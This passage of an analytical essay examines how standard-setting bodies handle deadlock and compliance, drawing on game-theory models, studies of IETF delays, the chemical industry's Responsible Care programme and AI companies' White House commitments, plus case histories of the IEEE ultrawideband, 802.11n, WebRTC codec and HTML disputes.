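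The four companies can keep everyone in without fines by agreeing that the standard lapses as soon as anyone quits. A quitter then gets 0, so it prefers to stay and get 2. The threat is believable because the three remaining companies would each lose 1 by keeping the standard, so they would want to drop it anyway.

The same rule does not persuade the fifth company to join, since it gets 12 by staying outside and would get only 5 by joining. The other four could threaten to abandon the standard unless it joins, but they would each lose 2 by doing so, so the fifth may not believe them. Every company would rather be the outsider, so each may wait for the others to sign first, much as in a war of attrition.

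A larger industry makes the problem much worse. With 20 companies and the same numbers, four can still form a stable group, and the 16 outsiders get 12 each. If all 20 complied, each would get 50. They could agree that the standard takes effect only if everyone joins, but if one refused, the other 19 would have to give up 47 each.

A lapse rule also works only if companies notice cheating soon enough. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models agreements between states that end for good once either side discovers a violation. If the model is applied to the group of four, a company earns 2 a year forever by complying, or 9 a year until discovery and nothing afterwards by cheating. A company that discounts future income at 10 percent a year will comply only if the others would catch it within about two and a half years. At 25 percent, the limit is about one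 year.

Uneven terms make cheating more tempting. If one company's costs are 11.5 instead of 10 because the standard suits its rivals' products better, it nets only 0.5 from complying. At a 10 percent discount rate, the others then have to catch it within seven months to deter it from cheating.

If a lapse rule is not enough, the remaining option is to penalize cheats. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed *g*/*q*, where *g* is the net gain from cheating and *q* is the chance of detection. Here *g* is 9 − 2 = 7. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 35, or three and a half times the cost of complying. If inspections raise the chance to one in two, a penalty above 14 is enough.

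A voluntary body will usually struggle to impose a penalty of 35. It can expel a member or withdraw a logo, but the company then loses at most what the membership or logo is worth to it, and companies that never joined lose nothing. Suing for breach of contract is also difficult because, as Chiao and colleagues note, many bodies ask members to sign only a general promise to follow the rules, or nothing at all.

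In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite contract studies with some evidence that coercive sanctions can crowd out self-enforcement. A weak fine could therefore do harm if companies started to treat it as the price of cheating and stopped enforcing the agreement themselves.

### When safety pays for itself

The worked example assumes that compliance costs a company more than it gets back, but this isn't true of every safety standard. *Standards for Global Markets* (2010) gives the example of a person buying a gas stove, who may want to know that it meets a standard designed to prevent leaks. If compliance in the worked example also brought a company extra sales worth 8 a year, the company would gain 11 for a cost of 10 and would comply whatever its rivals did. An insurer could have the same effect by charging compliant companies 8 a year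 less, and so could courts if non-compliant companies expected to pay an extra 8 a year in damages.

These incentives work only if customers, insurers or courts can tell who complies. They are also weaker when the harm falls on people other than the customer. A stove buyer wants to protect their own kitchen, but a factory's customers may live far from its pollution.

Fear of a shared scandal does not reliably make companies comply. If one company's accident damages the whole industry's reputation, each company's precautions benefit its rivals too, and the 3 in the example already includes this kind of benefit. The fear changes a company's behaviour if the company is large enough to bear much of the damage itself, or if a single violator would destroy the benefit for everyone. Suppose complying still costs 10, but each of the five companies gets 15 if all of them comply and nothing otherwise.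 Each nets 5 when all comply, and a company that quits gets 0. No company then wants to quit, although one that doubts its rivals will still hesitate to spend 10. AI developers might be in this position if the public would blame all of them for one company's accident.

Setting some safety standards is partly a coordination problem. Companies benefit from a common test method because it makes their results comparable, and from a common format for incident reports because it helps them learn from each other's accidents. They may disagree about which method or format to use, but once they have chosen one, they have little reason to use another. They have more reason to break rules that require them to run the tests honestly or report embarrassing incidents, because breaking those rules can save money or protect their reputations. A single document can contain both kinds of rule. Do Not Track,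 for instance, combined a common signal for web browsers with a duty that would have cost advertising companies money.

### Which failures need a tiebreaker

Fearon objects to sorting problems into coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas, because parties nearly always have to bargain over which deal to make and then have to keep it. His model is about states, but it also fits companies writing a costly safety standard.

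If the parties expect nobody to keep the deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously. They can hold out indefinitely, or concede at once with no intention of complying. Both deadlock and quick agreement over a safety standard may therefore result from a lack of enforcement. If a deadlock has this cause, a tiebreaker would only produce a document that companies ignore.

Better enforcement can make agreement harder, because companies fight more over rules that will bind them. Patience also makes enforcement easier but agreement slower. If companies discount the future at 5 percent instead of 10, the group of four has five years to catch a cheat instead of two and a half. But the mean delay in the earlier contest between two designs also doubles, from 3.3 years to 6.7, and with a safety standard the public would be at risk for twice as long.

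Companies deadlocked over a compatibility standard mainly need a tiebreaker, because most losers will follow the winning design once it is chosen. Companies that agree on a safety standard but don't follow it need enforcement instead, unless customers, insurers or a credible lapse rule already make compliance worthwhile. If the terms of a safety standard are disputed, both may be needed, and the tiebreaker should avoid one-sided terms because they make the loser more tempted to cheat.

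Fragmentation is harder to fix. A tiebreaker can even cause it if the side likely to lose can easily start a rival body. This happens less often with compatibility standards because companies benefit from sharing a network. With safety standards, companies can keep looking for the rules that cost least to follow until a regulator, an insurer or a large customer decides which standards to accept.

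## Statistical studies of delay and compliance

The models make two testable predictions. Committees should take longer to agree when their members gain more from winning, and companies should neglect a costly safety standard if nobody penalises them. Internet standards are a good test of the first prediction, and the American chemical industry is a good test of the second. Evidence on AI companies' promises to the White House also tests the second, but less directly.

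### Commercial conflict at the IETF

Internet standards took longer to write as the internet became a business. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 percent by 2001. Simcoe tried to measure how much of the extra time came from companies fighting over the outcome. Microsoft and AOL, for example, were fighting over instant messaging when both sent proposals to the same working group. The IETF had very few competitors, so companies could not easily avoid such fights by going to another body.

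IETF working groups received 3,521 proposals between 1993 and 2003, and Simcoe analysed the 2,601 that their authors revised at least once. Of these, 1,053 became standards, 553 were published without the IETF's endorsement, 933 expired, and 62 were still open when the data ended. A standard took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision.

To measure conflict, Simcoe examined more than 690,000 emails to the groups' mailing lists. His measure, nicknamed the "suit-to-beard ratio", is the share of organisations on a group's list that had commercial addresses in the year before a proposal arrived. This is only a proxy, because a group full of companies might agree on everything. But companies tend to participate in large numbers when a standard is closely related to their products, which is also when they have the most to lose.

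The more commercial groups may also work on harder problems, so simply comparing them with less commercial ones could mislead. Simcoe therefore used the unendorsed documents, which the IETF labels "Informational" or "Experimental", as a control group. They go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same working group, but nobody has to comply with them, so a company has little reason to hold one up. Both kinds of document should take longer if commercial groups are slow only because their work is complex, but only the standards should if the reason is conflict.

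Simcoe found that each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the unendorsed documents. Commercial participation grew by about 30 points over the period, so the table shows Simcoe's estimates multiplied by 30.

| Method | Change for unendorsed documents | Change for standards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published documents | −99 days | +135 days | 234 days |
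| Only documents with similar characteristics | −39 | +165 | 204 |
| Same, comparing documents within each working group | +21 | +183 | 162 |
| Correcting for documents that switched track | −192 | +177 | 369 |

The last column gives the estimated effect of conflict. Simcoe's main estimate, in the first row, is 234 days, or nearly eight months. Part of that difference comes from unendorsed documents, which came out faster in more commercial groups, perhaps because companies could put more staff on the work. The 234-day estimate is right if the extra staff would have sped up standards just as much; otherwise the effect is closer to 135 days. The estimates for standards alone vary less, from about four and a half months to six.

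Simcoe does not give the share of the slowdown that conflict explains, but it can be estimated roughly from the published trends. The time needed to finish a standard grew by 49 days a year, or 490 days over a decade. An effect of 135 days would be 28 percent of that increase, and one of 234 days would be 48 percent. The unendorsed documents also slowed down, by 31 days a year, although there was little in them to fight over. So conflict probably explains between a quarter and a half of the slowdown, and the rest had other causes, such as more complex technology or overloaded reviewers.

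The effect was largest where companies were bringing out new products. Each extra point of commercial participation added 9 days for application standards, such as those for messaging, but had no measurable effect for standards for routing data, most of which predated the commercial rush. Proposals with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise, since they usually worked on only one or two standards and could not trade support across several. That result is less certain, because the difference shrinks to three months and loses statistical significance when proposals are compared within working groups.

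The control group would be poor if authors moved their most controversial standards onto the unendorsed track. This does happen, as with one proposal that went through 48 revisions as a would-be standard before the IETF published it as an Informational document. Simcoe corrected for such switches by checking first drafts for words such as "MUST" and "SHALL", which authors use to mark the requirements of an intended standard. The estimated effect rose to 369 days, with a wide margin of error, so switching does not seem to explain the result. The result also held when Simcoe added the expired proposals. Some of these were presumably deadlocked, but the data do not distinguish them from proposals whose authors lost interest.

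Simcoe found that later documents cited slow standards more often than quick ones, but found no such pattern for unendorsed documents. This fits the idea that a long contest selects better proposals. However, important standards may attract both more citations and more disputes, in which case the delay itself did not improve the standards.

### Responsible Care without sanctions

Simcoe could leave compliance aside because companies that need compatible products have good reason to follow internet standards. Companies had no such reason to follow Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of conduct. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the industry rose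 from 40 to 58 percent, and polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. It set no limits on pollution, and each company chose its own targets. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent in results signed by their chief executives. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

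King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), asked whether this was enough. They used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which plants report their toxic emissions, and covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 of these companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless solvent. They compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected for its size and line of business.

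Members tended to be large, well-known companies that specialised in chemicals, as one would expect if the companies with the most reputation to lose were the keenest to repair it. They also tended to pollute more than other companies of their size and type. A polluter might join to learn from cleaner companies, or because membership makes it look more responsible than it is. King and Lenox could not tell which motive explained the pattern, or rule out that members just reported their emissions more carefully.

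The companies that joined were dirtier than those that didn't, so comparing the two groups' emissions would be biased against the programme. Comparing how fast they improved is fairer. Before 1990, the two groups had cut their emissions at about the same rate. The table shows how much each group's annual rate of improvement then changed, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
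|---|---|---|
| Between companies | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Within each company over time | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Between plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Within each plant over time | +19.3 | +10.7 |

Non-members sped up more than members in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant each time. Members still cut their pollution, and the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but companies outside the programme contributed at least their share of that reduction.

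King and Lenox also measured improvement relative to other plants of the same size and type. Members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself. That test has little power because it relies on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The safest reading is that membership brought no visible improvement, and it is much less certain whether membership made companies worse.

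Responsible Care might also have led non-members to speed up, if campaigners and regulators turned their attention to the companies that had not signed. King and Lenox raise this possibility. If this happened, a comparison between members and non-members counts some of the programme's benefit against it. The study also does not cover worker safety or emergency planning, which were part of the code.

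Later research on plants between 1988 and 2001 had less favorable results. Plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with statistically similar plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year.

King and Lenox trace the weakness to the members' aim of protecting their industry's reputation. Overfishing reduces fishermen's own catch, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging that reputation. A trade association can protect it by influencing public opinion, without reducing pollution.

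### Adding outside certification

A federal government report credited the research with a direct role in reforming Responsible Care, King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. By 2002, the programme had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox told the newspaper that the industry had been getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

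From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to obtain certification from an outside auditor. The programme is an unusually useful case because it ran first without outside checks and then with them. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants, some owned by members and some not, from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

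Certification may still have had a benefit too small to detect in these results, especially for something as rare as a serious accident. But they are disappointing for anyone who hoped that auditors alone would fix the problem.

One possible explanation is that the penalty for cheating stayed too small. Certification can raise the chance of detection, but it does little to deter cheating if a company that fails an audit loses only its membership. Auditors may also have checked companies' management systems rather than their emissions. A company can have a complete, well-documented system and still emit as much as before.

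King and Lenox point to the nuclear industry as a case where self-regulation worked better. American power companies run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. It has twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute had other advantages, including fewer members and less competition between them, so its record does not show that the regulator was the reason it worked better. But its members knew that a bad inspection could have much worse consequences than losing their membership.

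### Scoring AI companies' promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

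Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their promises by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The disagreements arose partly because some commitments were vague, such as the promise to "protect children", which didn't specify how.

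The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators each, while Apple had 4. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, compared with 43 percent for the eight that signed in September 2023.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, against 39 percent for the other ten companies. The members build the most capable models, and the commitments fit such companies better than those that mostly use other companies' models, so the difference should not be credited to the association.

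Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 percent, but companies that made no such content automatically received full marks. The seven that did make it still averaged 84 percent, and many of them followed the same industry standard for labels.

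Individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 7 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its AI models could do, which helps to advertise them. Every company also belonged to a forum for sharing information, but fewer than half showed that they had shared any with other companies. This looks a lot like the behavior that the theoretical models predict when promises are not enforced, where companies do what is easy or what helps to sell the product.

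The scores may understate compliance, though. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfill the other seven privately and still score zero on them. Secrecy is easiest to defend for model weight security, the lowest-scoring area, because a detailed account of a company's safeguards could help a thief. Companies may also lack permission to reveal what they have told a government. Some companies scored zero for protecting model weights although they largely do not develop models. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security with public evidence, so others could probably disclose more.

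Other errors overstate compliance, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta scored a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also relied on what companies wrote about themselves and did not inspect anything.

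More fundamentally, the scores cannot show whether the voluntary promises changed what companies did. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, before and after the programme began. The AI study has neither comparison, so a company that scored 83 percent might have done the same things without signing.

The scores show that signing is a weak predictor of what a company will do. All 16 companies made essentially the same promises, but their scores range from 13 to 83 percent. Joining Responsible Care was no better a predictor of a chemical company's pollution, and if anything members did worse than non-members.

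### What a test of tiebreakers would need

None of these studies tests a tiebreaker. In Simcoe's data, the stakes rose while the IETF kept the same decision rule, with chairs calling rough consensus throughout. The finding that conflict causes delay therefore supports the models' account of vested interest, but it does not show whether a different rule would have produced standards sooner. The studies of Responsible Care come closer to testing an institutional change, but that change was third-party certification, which checks compliance and does not settle disputes over a standard's content.

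Chiao and colleagues collected data on the rules of 59 standard-setting bodies but not on their results, so their study does not show which bodies finished standards sooner or whose standards companies adopted. Of the 59, 34 percent approved standards by majority vote, 27 percent by supermajority and 13 percent by consensus. The researchers could not establish the rule for the rest. Only about five bodies had a mechanism for resolving disputes, too few for a convincing statistical comparison even if the results were available.

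Age would also complicate such a comparison. The bodies that used consensus were much older than most of the others, and many of the newer ones were small groups of companies that already wanted the same thing. If the newer bodies were faster, their voting rules might not be the reason. Simcoe notes that consortia organised by a handful of large companies may similarly gain speed by giving up open participation.

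Tiebreakers could also look worse than they are. If sponsors with strong proposals avoid tiebreakers, as the forum-shopping model suggests, the remaining proposals will be weaker. A body may also adopt a tiebreaker because its members are already stuck, in which case its disputes would be harder to begin with. A fair test would need a body that introduced a tiebreaker for an unrelated reason, kept much the same members, and had good records of delay and adoption before and after the change.

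## Deadlock in wireless and video standards groups

Two IEEE groups working on fast wireless links met in Hawaii in the same week of January 2006. Both needed 75 percent approval for technical decisions. One abandoned its project, and the other agreed unanimously on a draft.

The ultrawideband group, 802.15.3a, gave up. IEEE had authorised it in December 2002 to write a standard for cheap, low-power radios that could send at least 110 megabits per second across a room, enough for high-definition video.

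### From 23 proposals to two

Euro Tech News' *IEEE gives up on UWB standard* (2006) reports 23 early proposals. Companies soon began to merge them. Texas Instruments, Intel and Philips found their designs similar enough to combine, according to Internet News' *TI, Intel and CE Companies Form UWB Juggernaut*. By July 2003, only two proposals remained.

Multiband OFDM (MB-OFDM), one of the two competing ultrawideband proposals, divides the spectrum into 14 bands and hops between them. The other, direct-sequence ultrawideband (DS-UWB), spreads a coded signal so thinly across a wide range of frequencies that other receivers pick up only faint noise. *Ultra Wideband Technology and the Struggle to Adopt a Standard* (Malakooty, 2006) describes the alliances that formed around them. Intel, Sony, Hewlett-Packard and nearly 150 others backed MB-OFDM through what became the WiMedia Alliance. Motorola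 and its chip-making spin-off Freescale led the UWB Forum, which had just over 100 members and backed DS-UWB.

Members chose between the two designs by simple majority, and the winner then needed 75 percent in a confirmation vote. If it fell short, the chair asked those who voted no what would change their minds, the proposers replied, and everybody voted again. If the design failed a second time, members went back to choosing between the two.

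The table shows six confirmation votes. The figures come from the group's minutes: *Albuquerque Meeting Minutes* (Miller, 2003), *Orlando Meeting Minutes* (Wineinger, 2004), *San Antonio Meeting Minutes* (Wineinger, 2004), *Monterey Meeting Minutes* (Wineinger, 2005) and *Vancouver Meeting Minutes* (Rasor, 2005).

| Meeting | Design | Yes | No | In favour | Extra yes votes needed from opponents |
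|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | MB-OFDM | 96 | 69 | 58% | 28 |
| March 2004 | MB-OFDM | 85 | 50 | 63% | 17 |
| November 2004 | MB-OFDM | 83 | 80 | 51% | 40 |
| January 2005 | DS-UWB | 82 | 70 | 54% | 32 |
| January 2005, later the same day | DS-UWB | 65 | 52 | 56% | 23 |
| November 2005 | MB-OFDM | 56 | 49 | 53% | 23 |

Each camp won majorities, and each had a blocking minority when the other was ahead. After March 2004 neither came as close again.

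### Why members voted no

Members who opposed MB-OFDM gave many technical reasons. Heberling and Gifford (2004), in *Report on the unresolved no comments for the MERGED PROPOSAL #1*, counted about 531 comments against it over three votes and complained that the proposers had left most of them unresolved. Both worked for Freescale, so that complaint should be read with some caution. About a quarter of the comments, 138, concerned the rules of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC required tests of hopping radios with the hopping switched off, which could have forced MB-OFDM devices to use less power and lose range. Another 57 comments were about how soon products would be ready, and 30 were about interference with other radios.

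Light Reading's *UWB in Limbo* (2003) quotes an anonymous source, evidently an MB-OFDM supporter, as saying that the FCC question "was never really a problem". In this account the main roadblock was patents, because MB-OFDM's backers had promised only reasonable licence terms, while Motorola's side had promised free licences.

When DS-UWB came up for confirmation in July 2004, the other camp raised much the same objections in return. Wineinger (2004) collected them in *Consolidation of Explanations for No Vote on Confirmation*. Opponents asked whether the FCC had certified the current version, doubted that Freescale's chips matched the proposal, and worried that 15 companies might hold patents on it.

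Some of these objections were surely sincere, but it looks as if many members would have voted no whatever the proposers answered. The FCC approved MB-OFDM in March 2005, which dealt with the most common complaint against it, yet 49 of 105 voters still opposed it that November. The group's co-chairs had asked for written objections two days before the vote and received none. Honest doubts were still possible, because regulators outside the United States had yet to approve either design.

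A few members seem to have belonged to neither camp. According to Miller's minutes, one voted no because the two sides would not cooperate, but would have accepted any single compromise. Another thought both designs were feasible. A third promised to support whichever design a joint evaluation recommended. Neutral members can break a tie, but these three withheld their support until the camps compromised or took part in a joint evaluation.

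The camps distrusted each other. During an MB-OFDM presentation in November 2004, a Motorola member complained that instant messages to a group called "mboa-floor-strategy" were popping up on the presenter's screen, and called them evidence of bloc voting. The WiMedia side accused its rivals of bringing in paid consultants to vote. The chair, Bob Heile, moved the group to anonymous voting, partly because of worries about blocs, but that did not produce a 75 percent majority either.

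### Failed attempts at a joint proposal

The DS-UWB camp wanted to put both designs into one standard, linked by a "common signalling mode". This was a slow, shared signal that would let the two kinds of radio detect each other, avoid interference and exchange some data. In March 2004 members voted 62 to 54 against even setting up a committee to examine the idea. MB-OFDM's supporters argued that it would add cost and complexity, and that customers wanted a single design.

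The idea returned in January 2005 as a motion to combine the designs as two equal options. Heile asked Anuj Batra of Texas Instruments, the author of record for MB-OFDM, whether he agreed, and Batra said no. He argued that a proposal belonged to its authors until it won 75 percent. Another member could find no such rule, but the group held its usual vote anyway, so in practice the authors had a veto over mergers. Batra also said that the other camp had rejected a compromise he offered. A DS-UWB supporter recalled an offer to make MB-OFDM compulsory and DS-UWB optional, which would have been a modest concession.

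Motorola made a last attempt in November 2005, proposing to give MB-OFDM the lower frequencies and DS-UWB the higher ones so that both could go to market in different products. One member asked whether dividing the market might break antitrust law, and the co-chair ruled that the group could not discuss it. The plan lost 34 to 27.

### The vote to disband

By then the MB-OFDM camp had less need of IEEE because it had decided to publish its own specification. It promised to offer the specification to IEEE "once the blockage is cleared", as Internet News' *Alliance to Publish UWB Standard* reported. In early 2005, companies in both WiMedia and Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted the design to Ecma. Ecma published it that December and planned to send it to ISO and IEC for fast-track approval, according to RF Globalnet's *Ecma Releases UWB Standard Based On WiMedia UWB Radio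 Platform* (2005).

This was forum shopping, and it also left both sides under much less pressure to concede inside IEEE. In the war-of-attrition model, neither side earns anything until one concedes. Here, each side could block the other's design while preparing to sell its own.

On 17 January 2006 the group voted by 71 to 4, with 10 abstentions, to recommend withdrawing the project (McInnis, 2006, *Waikoloa TG3a Interim Meeting Minutes*). The two camps had failed to reach a 75 percent majority in the previous three years. According to eWeek, they also issued a joint statement in favour of letting the market develop several ultrawideband technologies.

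Heile (2006), in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, told IEEE staff that the project was being withdrawn because the process was "in total deadlock". According to Heile, one alliance had been willing to move forward with a joint proposal, while the other was not and "had sufficient votes to block forward progress". Heile did not name the second alliance, but the minutes point to the MB-OFDM side. The DS-UWB side had also contributed to the deadlock by spending two years blocking a design that usually had majority support. Heile added that it was probably too early for a standard anyway, given the uncertainty about regulation and the market.

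Heile, in *Proposed action on 802.15.3a PAR withdrawal*, warned the committee overseeing all of IEEE's 802 network standards that such clashes between factions were becoming more common and that the 75 percent rule made blocking relatively easy. Sherman (2006) replied under the same title with possible remedies, including lowering the threshold to 66 percent, voting by organisation instead of by individual, and automatically splitting any project that reached a stalemate.

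The lower threshold would probably not have been enough, since none of the six votes in the table reached 66 percent. Splitting the project would have ended the argument, but IEEE had tried that in the 1990s, when it gave Hewlett-Packard's rival to Fast Ethernet a separate working group. That group closed by 1997 because no other company had built the technology.

### What happened in the market

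Belkin announced a wireless USB hub with Freescale's DS-UWB chips in January 2006. Three months later, Motorola and Freescale left the UWB Forum, the alliance they had led. *UWB standardization effort ends in controversy* (Geer, 2006) found that the lack of a single standard had hurt adoption because companies held off making products while they waited for IEEE.

MB-OFDM did only slightly better. ISO and IEC published it as an international standard in 2007, and some laptops and USB hubs used it. Few people bought these products, and in 2009 the WiMedia Alliance announced that it would close. Many phones now contain ultrawideband chips, but they mainly measure distance and follow a different IEEE standard.

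MB-OFDM failed to catch on even though it had a published standard and its main rival was gone. The deadlock had delayed it, and an earlier decision might have helped. It also faced strong competition from the next version of Wi-Fi, which Malakooty expected to match its speed and reach about 300 feet, compared with 80 feet for ultrawideband.

### How the Wi-Fi group reached a compromise

That version of Wi-Fi was 802.11n, the work of the other group in Hawaii. That group had also seemed as if it could split. Three coalitions had agreed on a joint proposal in the autumn of 2005, but in October an Intel-led group called the Enhanced Wireless Consortium announced its own specification. Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006) quotes the head of Airgo, a rival chip company, who accused the consortium of trying to bypass IEEE. It also quotes an executive at Atheros, a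 consortium member, who said that the joint committee had made little progress until the consortium appeared.

Intel helped lead the dominant camp in both disputes, so its willingness to compromise must have depended on the circumstances, which differed in several ways.

Wi-Fi already had a large market, so new products had to work with the equipment people owned, and a company that broke away risked losing those customers. Companies developing ultrawideband didn't face this risk because the technology had no existing market.

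The Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies products and awards the Wi-Fi logo, made clear that it would take no part in the consortium's efforts outside the IEEE group. This made leaving the group less attractive. In the ultrawideband dispute, the WiMedia Alliance planned to certify products but was also one of the two camps.

The 802.11n coalitions could also compromise more easily, because they all wanted to use several antennas at once and the draft could include further techniques as options. Engineers had worked out a common signalling mode for the ultrawideband designs in some detail, so Tech Monitor exaggerated a little when it said the designs' fundamental differences made a compromise "all but impossible". But the common mode offered little to a camp that expected to win the market without it.

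Membership overlapped more in Wi-Fi than in ultrawideband. The Wi-Fi consortium brought together Intel and Broadcom, which had started in opposing coalitions. Malakooty named only four companies that belonged to both ultrawideband alliances, and none was a major manufacturer.

A comparison of two groups cannot show which of these differences mattered most. The compromise was less complete than the unanimous vote suggests. When the full 802.11 working group voted on the draft that spring, fewer than half were in favour, and IEEE did not approve the final standard until September 2009, long after companies had begun selling products based on drafts.

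### The dispute over video calls in browsers

The IETF has no 75 percent rule, but one of its working groups deadlocked in a similar way. The group was writing protocols for WebRTC, a set of standards that lets people make video calls in a web browser without installing anything else. Two browsers can exchange video only if they share a codec, a method of compressing the picture, so the group wanted to name one that every browser must include.

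Cisco, Ericsson and Microsoft were among the companies that preferred H.264, an international standard already built into most phones and video-conferencing equipment. Companies that shipped H.264 generally had to pay a pool of patent holders. Google and Mozilla preferred VP8, which Google had acquired in 2010 and offered for free. Mozilla lets anyone redistribute its free Firefox browser, which is hard to combine with a fee for each copy.

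It was not certain that VP8 was free to use. In March 2013 Google announced a licence agreement with 11 companies that might have had patent claims on it. That month Nokia told the IETF that it held dozens of relevant patents and did not intend to license them.

In October 2013, Cisco tried to remove the other side's main objection by offering to publish free H.264 software and pay the patent pool's fees for anyone who used its ready-made copy. This was close to the side payment that economists' models recommend, in which a supporter of one design covers part of the other side's costs. Mozilla agreed to use the software in Firefox. But the offer did not cover people who built their own copy, and some products could not download software from Cisco.

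About a week later, at a meeting in Vancouver, the chairs tested support for each codec. Both had many supporters and many opponents, so there was no rough consensus for either. The chairs then suggested a ranked vote, and participants also discussed the IETF's experimental methods for deadlocked groups (RFC 3929), which include random selection. Many objected to holding any vote in a body that is supposed to avoid them. The chairs settled for a straw poll on a long list of options, including H.261, a codec so old that its patents had expired, but the poll did not produce a winner.

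The group agreed in November 2014 to require both codecs, and the IETF published the resulting standard, RFC 7742, in 2016. Browsers and other WebRTC devices that handle video must support VP8 and H.264, although the group said it would reconsider the requirement for the other devices if one codec proved to be royalty-free. Products in a looser category, called "compatible", can use any codec.

The compromise gave each side its preferred codec in every browser, but each had to accept the other's patent costs and risks. It was more useful than letting each browser choose, because a product with only one codec could still call any browser that followed the standard. It was also fairly cheap for large companies, which could add a second codec in software, whereas ultrawideband devices would have needed more complicated radio hardware.

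The IETF could not force anyone to comply. Apple's Safari browser began supporting WebRTC in 2017 with only H.264, and added VP8 in 2019.

### What the cases say about voting rules

The 75 percent rule cannot by itself explain the ultrawideband deadlock, because the 802.11n group reached a compromise under the same rule and the WebRTC group deadlocked without it.

The supermajority rule still mattered, because MB-OFDM would have won by November 2003 under a simple majority. But Motorola's camp had chips in development and could have left IEEE to sell them, so the market might have fragmented two years earlier. A tiebreaker would have carried the same risk. A coin toss in 2013 would have saved the WebRTC group a year, but browser makers on the losing side might have ignored the result.

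Delay helped the WebRTC group more than the ultrawideband group. Cisco's offer made H.264 easier for Mozilla to accept, which probably helped the later agreement on both codecs. The FCC approved MB-OFDM while the ultrawideband group was waiting, but support for the design was lower afterwards than in 2003. By then, the camps could take their work elsewhere. A company that can leave easily has less reason to make concessions, whether the body decides by vote or by rough consensus.

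These three cases are not a random sample. Spectacular failures attract reporters and academics, while a group that quietly merges its proposals may leave only minutes. Someone who studied only deadlocked groups would find rival alliances, patent disputes and demanding approval rules, and might blame the failures on them. But 802.11n had rival alliances and the same approval rule, and it still produced a standard. Even the comparison between the two IEEE groups involves some selection, since Network Computing paired them because their outcomes were so different. A fairer study would track every IEEE 802 project that had competing proposals from start to finish. If Heile was right that such clashes were becoming common, there should be enough of them to compare.

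## The split over HTML and the failure of Do Not Track

The ultrawideband camps took their designs elsewhere after years of failed votes. Web browser makers split from W3C in 2004 because they thought it was writing the wrong standard for HTML, the language of web pages. For years, HTML had two competing specifications.

W3C also ran the working group on Do Not Track, a signal that lets people ask websites not to track them. The group's chairs used their power to settle disputes, but too few websites adopted the result.

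### Two versions of HTML

W3C planned to replace HTML with XHTML, a stricter language that follows the rules of XML, a general format for structured data. Browsers had always tried to display pages with mistakes, but a program that reads XML has to stop at the first error. XHTML 2, the version W3C was working on, also broke compatibility with existing pages. A browser maker that switched to it would have gained little and annoyed its users.

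After a W3C workshop in 2004, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to improve HTML itself. The journalist Catalin Cimpanu, quoted in *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019), also blames the split on W3C's slow pace.

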